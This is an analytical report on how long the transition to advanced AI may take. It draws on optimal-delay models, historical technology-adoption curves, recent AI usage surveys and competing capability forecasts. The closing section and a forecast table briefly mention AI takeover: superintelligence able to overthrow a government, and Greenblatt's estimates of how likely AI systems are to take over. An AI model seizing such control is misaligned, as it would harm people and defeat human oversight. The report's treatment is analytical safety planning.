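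A good policy response can make speed safer even then, because one safety measure may protect against many experiments at once. Wastewater monitoring for new pathogens can do this, but protective equipment can't, since every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the effect of speed on this kind of risk is ambiguous. A complete stop would avoid this kind of risk, although any state risk would remain.

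In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, uses this to argue for acceleration in general: "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But a positive optimal rate only means that permanent stagnation isn't the safest choice, and AI development could still be too slow or too fast now. Even according to the passage 2PM quotes from the paper, faster growth can raise the risk if experiments become more dangerous at a higher pace.

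### Delay also costs lives

The calculations above count only existential catastrophes. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) also counts ordinary deaths, about 170,000 a day. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, and asks when they should want superintelligence if it could cure disease and ageing. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

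The simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If the launch succeeds, everyone's chance of dying drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a probability of failure x, launching gives people more expected years whenever

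(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk of failure below about 97%. That threshold depends heavily on the cure for ageing, and it falls to 33% if success adds only 20 years of life.

Launching later may be better still, if safety research makes failure less likely. But if people have an average of 40 years left to live, about 2.5% of them die in each year of waiting. If the risk of failure is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by about 2 percentage points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, so the best delay is only eight months. In the earlier example, the risk of failure was the same but the best delay was fourteen years. The difference is entirely due to ordinary deaths, which that example left out, counting only a 0.5% yearly risk of catastrophe during the wait.

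Other assumptions give longer delays. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best wait at 9.4 years if the initial risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, and at 58 years if the initial risk is 99% and falls by 0.1% a year. Giving less weight to distant years of life also favours waiting, as long as life after superintelligence isn't much better than life now.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once AGI exists and researchers can study the real system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years after that, and 2% from then on. The best pause before full deployment is then about 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%. Bostrom therefore advises moving quickly towards AGI and being ready to pause briefly at the end.

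The best length for the pause also depends on conditions during it. In the 80% case, it shrinks from 6.3 to 2.6 years if the death rate doubles once AGI exists, for example because AI has made wars and engineered pandemics more common. The best pause grows to 18 years if medicine almost eliminates ageing before superintelligence arrives. So someone who expects less powerful AI to produce good treatments for ageing has reason to accept a much longer transition.

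In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Much of the disagreement is about whose interests count. If future generations matter too, the loss from extinction is far greater than 1,400 years per person, and Bostrom cites his own 2003 paper as showing that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance. He doesn't recommend any particular policy in the paper, since nobody controls the launch date and a badly designed pause could make things worse.

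Bostrom's main calculation also assumes that a successful launch ends the danger at once. Delays in getting treatments to patients hardly affect the 97% threshold, which would still be about 95% if everyone had to wait twenty years. Continuing state risk lowers it much more. If there were a 1% risk each year after a successful launch of a catastrophe that killed everyone, life expectancy would be about 93 years instead of 1,400, and the threshold would fall to 57%.

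## Estimating how long adoption takes from past technologies

All of these calculations take the length of the transition as given, but planners have to estimate it. For the adoption part, they can draw on two centuries of records about how technologies such as railways, tractors and mobile phones spread. These records help explain why a technology that works can still take decades to come into general use, and how an estimate can easily be wrong by twenty years, though planners can't read the speed of AI adoption directly from them.

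### Reading an adoption curve

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, so a graph of the share of people or firms using a technology looks like a stretched S. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), trace the study of these curves to the economist Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 examined the spread of hybrid corn in the American Midwest. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

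share at time t = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

The ceiling, K, is the share that eventually adopts. The midpoint, m, is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling and is rising fastest. The growth rate, r, determines how steep the curve is.

The easiest way to understand r is through odds. When 10% of the eventual users have a technology, the odds are 1 to 9, and at 90% they are 9 to 1. On a logistic curve the odds grow at a constant rate r, and they have to grow 81-fold to get from 10% to 90%. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4, so

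years from 10% to 90% = 4.4 / r

Adoption takes 29 years to go from 10% to 90% if r is 0.15 a year, and 11 years if r is 0.4. For this to happen in 3 years, the odds have to more than quadruple every year. For it to happen in 10 years, they have to grow by about 55% a year, and for 30 years, by about 16%.

Adoption is also slow at both ends of the curve. Getting from 90% to 99% takes 2.4 / r years, which is another 16 years if r is 0.15. A plan that works only once nearly every hospital has repaired its software therefore needs much more time than one that works once most have.

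Estimating r from two surveys requires assuming a ceiling. Suppose 5% of firms use a tool now and 20% use it four years later. If all firms will eventually adopt it, r is about 0.39 and the tool takes 11 years to go from 10% to 90% of firms. If only 40% of firms will ever adopt it, r is about 0.49 and adoption approaches its ceiling sooner, but most firms never use the tool. Both curves pass through the same two points, so early data are a poor guide to where adoption will stop.

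Economists also disagree about why the curve has this shape. Comin and Mestieri (2014) describe several explanations in *Technology Diffusion*. In "epidemic" models, people learn about a technology from those who already have it, so awareness spreads slowly while there are few users. In "probit" models, firms differ in what they would pay or gain, and more of them find the technology worthwhile over time. The two can produce the same curve but call for different policies. Publicity would speed up adoption if firms hadn't heard of the technology, but would do little if they already knew it would lose them money.

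The logistic curve is also a poor guide to how much people use a technology. A company with one computer and a company with a thousand both count as adopters. When Comin and two colleagues fitted logistic curves to measures that included intensity of use, such as electricity output per person, the curves fit poorly in 53% of the 3,921 cases they could assess. In more than a thousand of those cases, the ceiling continued to rise because people kept finding new uses.

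### How long technologies take to reach a country

Economists who compare countries usually report the adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average lag of 45 years.

Few countries recorded when their first telephone or lorry arrived, so researchers infer the date from later growth in use. If they plot the use of a technology on a logarithmic scale, the curves for different countries have similar shapes. A country's curve is further right if the technology arrived later, and lower if people there use it less. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri Ferrer, 2013) reports that Indonesia's curve for steam and motor ships is 131 years to the right of Britain's, while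 Vietnam's curve for personal computers is only 11 years to the right of the American one.

The 2017 version of that paper, by Comin and Mestieri, covers 25 technologies in 139 countries and puts the average lag at 42 years. Lags have fallen faster in poor countries than in rich ones, so arrival dates have converged. But the gap in how heavily rich and poor countries use a technology is wider for recent inventions than for those from two centuries ago. On average, non-Western countries use a technology about half as intensively as Western countries do.

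Fink and colleagues extend this work to 31 technologies, adding mobile networks, wind and solar power, and electric cars. They estimate an average lag of 41 years, but a tenth of the estimates are 7 years or less and a tenth are 81 years or more.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
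| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

These figures measure the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in an average country. They don't measure how long it takes to spread through a leading country, and most people in the average country may still not have it when the lag ends. With a lag of 49 years, electricity arrived in an average country in about 1931, when electric motors already provided more than three quarters of the power driving machinery in American factories. Similarly, an AI tool for finding security holes could reach every country within two years while most hospitals still had nobody to install the fixes.

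### Electric motors in American factories

For a plan that depends on partial deployment ending, the spread of a technology within a country is often more relevant than its arrival there. Factory electrification is one of the best documented examples. Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982), reconstructed it from engineering journals and industrial statistics. Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in the United States in 1883. Their share of the total power capacity for driving machines then grew as follows:

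| Year | Share from electric motors |
|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% |
| 1899 | 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |
| 1939 | 86% |

Before electrification, a single steam engine or water wheel typically turned metal shafts along the factory ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

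The first factories to electrify kept almost all of this. In 1890 a Boston printing company ran its presses, folders and cutters from one 10-horsepower motor belted to a shaft the length of the room. Replacing steam with a motor suited small workshops, because small steam engines wasted a lot of coal. Large plants had less reason to change. Their big steam engines were fairly efficient, and the young electricity companies either couldn't supply large amounts of power or charged too much for it.

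From the 1890s, some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. Later they put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts altogether, which finally let them arrange machines in whatever order moved work through the factory fastest. That meant redesigning the factory and the jobs in it, a much bigger undertaking than replacing an engine.

The largest gains from electrification came late, so someone who judged it by its economic effects in 1910 would have badly underestimated it. Output per hour in manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year in the decades before 1919 and by 3.1% a year afterwards. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) quotes a 1990 estimate by the economic historian Paul David of how much electric motors contributed. He attributed about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity between the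 1910s and the 1920s to the growth of electric motors that drove machinery inside factories.

Old equipment also slowed the change. Devine's figures imply that electric motors accounted for all the net growth in factory power between 1909 and 1919, yet they made up only 53% of the total in 1919. Manufacturers had barely reduced their existing steam capacity. Some older plants kept using electric motors to turn their shafts until the 1960s.

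These figures also show that forecasts based on early growth can predict adoption much too soon. In 1899, a forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to the previous ten years, with a ceiling of 100%, would have expected electric motors to reach 90% by 1917. A forecaster who used the data from 1899 to 1909 would have expected them to reach it by 1927. They had reached only 86% by 1939. The growth rate r fell from 0.29 in the 1890s to 0.12 in the 1920s and 0.05 in the 1930s. Assuming a ceiling of 90% makes the later growth look steadier, but neither forecaster could have known what the ceiling would be.

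### Tractors and telephone exchanges

Users can be slow to adopt a technology because the old method is still cheaper, not because they are ignorant or badly organised. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) studies how tractors replaced horses on American farms between 1910 and 1960. Its model, in which farmers face no special obstacles and choose the cheaper method, can account for the slow spread. Early tractors were less useful than later ones. More importantly, horses required a lot of labour, which farmers could afford until wages rose.

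If firms put off using AI because people are cheaper for a certain job, a fall in the cost of AI could change their decision within a year. Cheaper AI does less to shorten a delay that comes from the layout of the factory or the structure of the organisation.

Telephone exchanges were slow to automate for organisational reasons. Early callers asked an operator to connect them by hand. Inventors developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, only began to adopt it on a large scale in the late 1910s. By 1940 machines had replaced operators in more than half of the network, and the company's last manual exchanges remained in use into the 1970s.

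Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation*, asked why AT&T took so long to automate telephone switching. They attribute the delay mainly to the production system that had grown up around the manual switchboard. AT&T had to adapt the new machines and the rest of the business to each other before it could replace the operators. Even then, mechanical switching was at first profitable only in larger markets, and it spread to smaller ones as costs fell or those markets grew.

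This case is useful for estimating AI adoption because the task looked narrow. AT&T was also very large and could plan the change centrally, advantages that most industries lack. A hospital system with hundreds of separate employers, software suppliers and insurers might find it harder to change all its parts together, even with much better technology.

### Choices that change the answer

Two people can reach very different estimates from the same history, because "how long did electricity take?" isn't a precise question. The table lists several answers, with the dates for 10% and 50% interpolated from Devine's figures.

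| What the estimator measures | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| First use in an American factory to 5% of power capacity | 1883–1899 | 16 |
| First use to 50% | 1883–1918 | 35 |
| First use to 86% | 1883–1939 | 56 |
| 10% to 50% | 1903–1918 | 15 |
| First sale of electricity to arrival in an average country | 1882–1931 | 49 |

Solar power's 56-year lag and 4G's 2-year lag differ partly because Fink and colleagues measure them from different stages. They date solar power from the silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, when it was far too expensive for ordinary electricity generation. They date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, after years of development. An estimator could also date AI from either an early or a late stage, such as the first neural networks in the 1950s or the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

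The plan should determine the date from which adoption time is measured. If its dangerous period begins when attackers get a certain capability, the useful figure is how long adoption by defenders takes from that day. Years of earlier research count only if they have left defenders better prepared.

Comin and colleagues measure the usage lag, which is how many years earlier the United States last used a technology as intensively as another country does. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, so its usage lag was 41 years, even though electricity had arrived in Uruguay long before 1990. Arrival dates are the better guide for a plan that needs only a few laboratories in each country to have a tool, while usage lags are better for a plan that needs the tool in every clinic.

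Adoption lags also vary widely between countries. For electricity, the lag was 19 years or less in a tenth of countries and 71 years or more in another tenth. If attackers can choose the least protected country, the longest lags are more relevant than the average.

**Type of user.** How much else users have to change is a better guide to adoption time than whether they are consumers or companies. A household can buy a phone without changing much else, but a factory may have to rebuild its production line. But industrial technologies aren't always slow. Fink and colleagues put the average lag for making steel with blown oxygen at 14 years, the same as for mobile phones and personal computers.

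Some measures can make adoption look faster than it was. The 4G figures count people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone that can use it. Counting new purchases can be just as misleading, as the factory data show. A safety feature fitted to every new car still takes years to reach most cars on the road.

### Biases in the historical record

Most of the technologies in these studies are successes. Fink and colleagues, like Comin and Mestieri, chose major technologies that both rich and poor economies had widely adopted. Supersonic airliners, for example, are missing, although many people in the 1960s expected them to become common. The average lag therefore measures how long a technology took to arrive, given that it eventually spread. Applying it to a new defence against AI-assisted attacks assumes that the defence will succeed, which may be the most doubtful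 part of the plan.

Researchers also have to discard many estimates for technologies that did succeed. Fink and colleagues could use only 57% of their 2,233 combinations of country and technology, because the other estimates were imprecise or put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. For 2G mobile networks, the average comes from 23 of the 110 countries with data. In the 2008 version of their paper, Comin and Hobijn could use about two thirds of their cases.

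The estimates can also depend on when the records begin. For tractors, which Fink and colleagues date from 1892, the median, 90th percentile and 99th percentile lags are all 69 years, which would mean that tractors reached a large share of the countries in 1961. Fertiliser, dated from 1910, shows the same cluster at 1961. The most likely explanation is that many countries' agricultural data begin around then. The method can't put a technology's arrival later than a country's first record of using it, so the estimates cluster at that date. Many of these countries may have had tractors earlier, in which case the average lag of 65 years is too long.

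Average adoption lags make recent technologies seem to spread faster than they do, because the averages leave out countries that haven't adopted them yet. For example, 4G launched in 2009 and the data end in 2023, so the longest lag anyone could observe is 14 years. The bias is strongest for the newest technologies.

But it can't explain the whole acceleration. Researchers have had more than a century to observe both railways and cars, and the average lag still fell from about 75 years for railways to 39 for cars. Comin and Hobijn found that lags were already falling long before digital technology. In the 2014 chapter, Comin and Mestieri report that for every ten years later a technology was invented, the lag between its invention and its adoption by countries was about four years shorter. They also cite evidence from within the United States that the time for a quarter of potential users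 to adopt a new product, usually a consumer good, fell during the twentieth century.

An average over two centuries probably overstates the lag for a technology invented today, because more than half of the observations in the WIPO study are for technologies invented before 1900, when messages and machines travelled far more slowly. The study also estimates that the lag falls by about 1.1% for each later year of invention. Extending that trend to a technology invented in 2022 gives a typical lag of about 8 years, rather than 41.

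But the estimate depends heavily on the trend used. For inventions since 1990, the lag falls by 5.7% a year, and the same calculation gives about a year and a half. That steeper trend comes entirely from 2G, 3G and 4G, three generations of one technology, each of which could reuse some of the masts, companies and customers of the one before. Fitting separate trends over the full two centuries gives about 10 years for advanced economies and 8 for developing ones. It seems unlikely that poorer countries will generally get new technologies first, so at least one of those trends has been extended too far beyond the data.

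Even if planners correctly forecast when a technology will arrive, they still have to estimate most of its adoption curve. They can do this by comparing it with past technologies that faced similar obstacles. A chatbot on an existing phone is more like a mobile service than an electric motor. An AI system that takes over a hospital's records, staffing and purchasing is more like the telephone exchange, because the hospital has to change many other things before the system is much use. Planners can therefore justify estimating two years for one plan and twenty for another, even when both use the same AI model.

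## Judging whether AI is spreading faster than past technologies

Figures for AI use at work in American surveys from late 2025 range from 12% to 78%. They can all be right because they count different things. Comparing the spread of AI with that of electric motors or mobile phones requires choosing one of these measures first.

### What the surveys count

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve, compares three surveys. The Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks, and received about 20,000 responses a round at the end of 2025. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming ask individuals every quarter about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked business executives about AI once, in November 2025. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), also reports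 a version of the Census figure in which each firm is weighted by its number of employees.

| What the figure counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function | December 2025 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers who used it at least once in the previous week | November 2025 | 35% |
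| Workers who used it daily in the previous week | November 2025 | 12% |
| Workers whose firms use language models, according to executives | November 2025 | 54% |
| Workers whose firms use any AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |

Firm size explains the difference between 18% and 32%. Large firms use AI more, so counting every firm equally gives the lower figure. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of all firms but employ 56% of workers.

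Allen thinks firm size also explains a considerable share of the 60-point gap between the Census figure and the executives' 78%, but weighting the Census figure by employees closes only 14 of those points. Much of the rest probably depends on who answers and what they count as using AI. Executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use it. Census respondents may report only substantial use, because until November 2025 the survey asked only about AI in "producing goods or services".

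When the Census Bureau broadened its question about AI use to cover any business function, the reported rate in manufacturing rose by 159%, from about 5% to 12%. That many factories probably didn't just start using AI, so a chart that joined the figures from before and after the change would show a sharp rise caused mostly by the new wording.

Use is also light. Of the executives in the Atlanta survey, 35% use AI for up to an hour a week and 29% use it for between one and five hours, which is at most an eighth of a 40-hour week.

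The surveys are even less informative about effects on output and jobs, and an adoption rate can't be used as a measure of either. Allen cites research in which senior leaders expected larger productivity gains and job losses than workers did, but those are only expectations. A July 2026 working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, reported by the trade publication TechInformed, found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

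### Growth compared with electric motors

The growth rate r of the logistic curve allows a rough comparison with the factory records. The table assumes that everyone eventually adopts.

| Measure | Change | r per year | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | 5.7% to 9.6%, year to September 2025 | 0.56 | 8 |
| Workers using generative AI at work | 31% to 41%, year to November 2025 | 0.42 | 10 |
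| Workers using it daily | 9% to 12%, year to November 2025 | 0.31 | 14 |
| Electric motors' share of factory power | 5% to 25%, 1899 to 1909 | 0.18 | 24 |

On these figures, AI is spreading about 1.7 to 3 times as fast as electric motors did at a similar stage. The comparison favors AI, because each motor counted only in proportion to its power, while a worker who asks a chatbot one question counts as a user. A fairer comparison would use the share of all work that AI does. Motor adoption also slowed later, and AI adoption might too.

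More recent data show steady growth. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. Firms used to overestimate how quickly their use would grow. In 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Their recent forecasts have been close. In late 2025, over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. These figures don't show how firms have responded to the models released since the spring.

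### The case for slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the best-known argument that AI will take decades to change society. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they aren't calling AI unimportant. They argue that a technology changes society only after several stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers first invent methods, such as large language models. Companies then turn the methods into products, and people and organisations decide whether to use them. Finally, the products spread through the economy as organisations change how they work. Rapid progress in methods doesn't remove the limits on the later stages.

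Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. A marketing team can try a new model for a week and drop it, but a hospital that wants AI to set drug doses needs trials, regulatory approval and staff who can tell when the system is wrong. A better model shortens only some of this work. The Census figures partly fit this argument. About 33% of professional services firms and 30% of financial firms used AI at the end of 2025, and health care lagged behind both. But finance is also heavily regulated, so regulation alone doesn't explain the pattern.

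The essay describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities. It recommends making society more resilient and warns that drastic measures to control superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. These recommendations depend on a long transition. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff, so they see no need to look beyond the world of advanced but controllable AI that they describe. If they are wrong about takeoff, institutions that need decades to adapt won't have enough time.

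*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but isn't evidence of how long adoption takes.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* while launching a research organisation. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly it affects society. They criticise both people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who want to preserve the obstacles. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to find out whether testing can safely be made faster, perhaps by doing more of it in simulation.

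Farrell and Shalizi (2026) are also sceptical that AI will replace human organisations. In *AI as Social Technology*, they write that AGI "does not hold out the promise of truly post-human bureaucracy".

The restatement is more open than the 2025 essay to the possibility that AI will automate AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously enough to test for it, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In the team's first trials, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that AI agents produced.

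### AI companies don't have to wait

Slow adoption outside AI companies holds back AI capability only if those companies need the rest of society to change before they can build better models. This is the main weakness in using adoption curves to forecast the transition. AI that automates AI research has to spread through only a handful of companies. Their work is already done on computers, the people who build the tools also use them, and no regulator has to approve each use.

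*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives figures for how quickly AI companies are adopting AI in their own research. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top 10% of researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. If Claude's share at Anthropic followed a logistic curve, it would go from 10% to 90% in about seven months. The same calculation gives 8 to 14 years for the wider economy. The Anthropic estimate uses only two data points, which are a poor basis for a forecast, as the early data on motors showed.

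Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, uses an example from mathematics to argue that the rejected research papers don't count against this. AI struggled with school mathematics competitions in 2024 but solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 2026, without showing much ability to ask profound questions or invent new fields. That limitation is serious in mathematics, because mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs. It matters less to AI companies, which mostly want training methods that work and can check whether one works by running it.

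Patel also gives the example of the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, which the researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented two years earlier. Patel argues that very persistent AI systems with knowledge of many fields could find other ideas that people have overlooked.

This is a good but incomplete reply to the argument from open-ended tasks. A company can easily check whether a change makes a small model train faster, but choosing which of a hundred promising changes deserves a month of expensive computing time takes judgment, and AI models still lag there. AI models may speed up most of the research long before they can do all of it.

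### Evidence that capability is accelerating

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) presents OpenAI's record of pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen.

In a paper for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

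In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) argues that the jump may have little to do with AI doing research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model OpenAI finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used computing power it had in reserve.

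The earlier data partly support this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Progress in those years came mainly from later stages of training, so the "seven times" figure compares 2026 with an unusually slow period for pretraining. Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the graph may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

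Pretraining loss also misses a lot of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. So the slow line before 2026 understates how fast OpenAI's models were improving.

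METR found that Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The estimated speed-up falls from 2 times to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance.

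The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, and each company has sped up only once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. On three of its four measures, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds an acceleration around the time reasoning models arrived.

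The dates suggest that both explanations are partly right. Anthropic's acceleration began in late 2025, but Claude led less than 1% of its research as recently as February 2026, so AI assistance probably didn't start it. METR likewise thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Future progress should help distinguish the two explanations. A one-off improvement in training would leave Anthropic progressing at a faster but steady rate, whereas the rate should keep rising if AI does more and more of the research.

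### Why the effects still look small

Critics of scenarios such as *AI 2040*, in which capability takes off sharply, also object that measured capability is a poor guide to what AI can change. If people 10 or 20 years ago had seen the test scores of today's models, many would probably have predicted a world in which AI held political power or had eliminated most office jobs. They might also have predicted major scientific breakthroughs. AI has begun to deliver those, at least in mathematics, but the other changes haven't happened.

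The critics offer several possible explanations. AI models may rely more on memory than people do, so high scores on familiar kinds of tasks may overstate how well they handle unfamiliar ones. A few slow steps may hold up an otherwise automated process. Or many capable AI systems may fail to build on one another's work, just as talented psychologists have sometimes spent decades on findings that later failed to replicate.

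It matters which explanation for the gap is right, because slow steps in ordinary organisations would not stop AI companies from automating their own research. But if the cause is that AI systems generalise poorly or fail to accumulate knowledge, that weakness should slow AI research too.

Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff reply that AI is already speeding up AI research, which is a real-world effect and probably the most important one, and that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted. Others doubt that there is much of a gap between AI's abilities and its effects. Someone told in advance that AI could reliably do three-hour programming tasks might have predicted the large market for coding tools that now exists, rather than the end of office work. On this view, people misjudged how much a high exam score implied about everything else.

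*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) addresses a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the transformation Patel describes. Patel concedes much of this and has long argued that models are less productive because they can't learn on the job as people do. Disappointing results in an ordinary office are therefore compatible with Patel's forecast. They are also weaker evidence about AI's effect at a company whose main work is writing code and running experiments.

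### Forecasts that disagree

Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Daniel Kokotajlo about how likely a short transition is in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Much of their disagreement is about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep finding more efficient ways to use a roughly fixed stock of computing power and data, and each improvement helps them find the next.

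People can look at the same progress and reach different conclusions because accelerating and slowing progress look almost identical at the start. Suppose AI research has just doubled the efficiency of AI software in one year. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, ten doublings (including the first), or a roughly thousandfold improvement, take a little over three years. If each takes 30% longer than the one before, because good ideas get harder to find, the same improvement takes 43 years.

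Software improvements can make AI more capable without wider adoption. If they run out, companies need more chips, power stations and data centres to make further progress, and more customers to pay for them, so adoption affects capability again.

Other forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a very short timeline from Christiano, an alignment researcher. *My AI Opinions*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a much wider range.

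| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government, if developers don't slow down | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
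| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Even Erdil's forecast implies very fast progress. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and robots will fold laundry at about human speed. A 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years is also too high for safety planners to ignore.

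Like other timelines, these forecasts do not estimate how long the whole transition will last. Some critics of *AI 2040* come closer, expecting the AI industry to gain power gradually. They think that in 10 to 20 years, control over AI will matter as much as control over the American or Chinese military does today.

### Fast capability with slow adoption

If Patel is right, AI will surpass the best experts in every field by the end of 2029. If daily use at work keeps growing at its 2025 rate, about a third of American workers will use AI every day by then, half by 2032, and 90% by 2039.

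Superintelligence would probably speed up adoption by doing much of the technical and training work itself. It could do less about a trial that has to follow patients for five years, a law that requires a doctor's signature, or a town that doesn't want the system. People could change the rules in all these cases, but they would have to decide to, and some will move faster than others. The average adoption rate might therefore rise sharply while a few sectors and countries remain decades behind.

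Planners therefore need two estimates. Capability forecasts help estimate when a danger will start, since an AI system can be dangerous while only one company has it. Adoption data help estimate when most hospitals, banks and governments will have changed how they work. If the danger starts in 2035 and those changes are complete in 2039, the exposed period lasts four years. If faster AI research brings the danger forward to 2029 but adoption doesn't speed up, that period grows to ten years.

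## Testing plans that rely on a lead over rivals

For part of that exposed period, only one company or country may have the dangerous capability. Many safety plans rely on this. In these plans, a careful developer slows down or stops and uses its lead to work on safety. These plans can work only if real leads last long enough.

### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, sorts plans by how much political will there is to carry them out. For each plan, Greenblatt estimates how much time people would have for safety work and how likely AI systems would be to take over.

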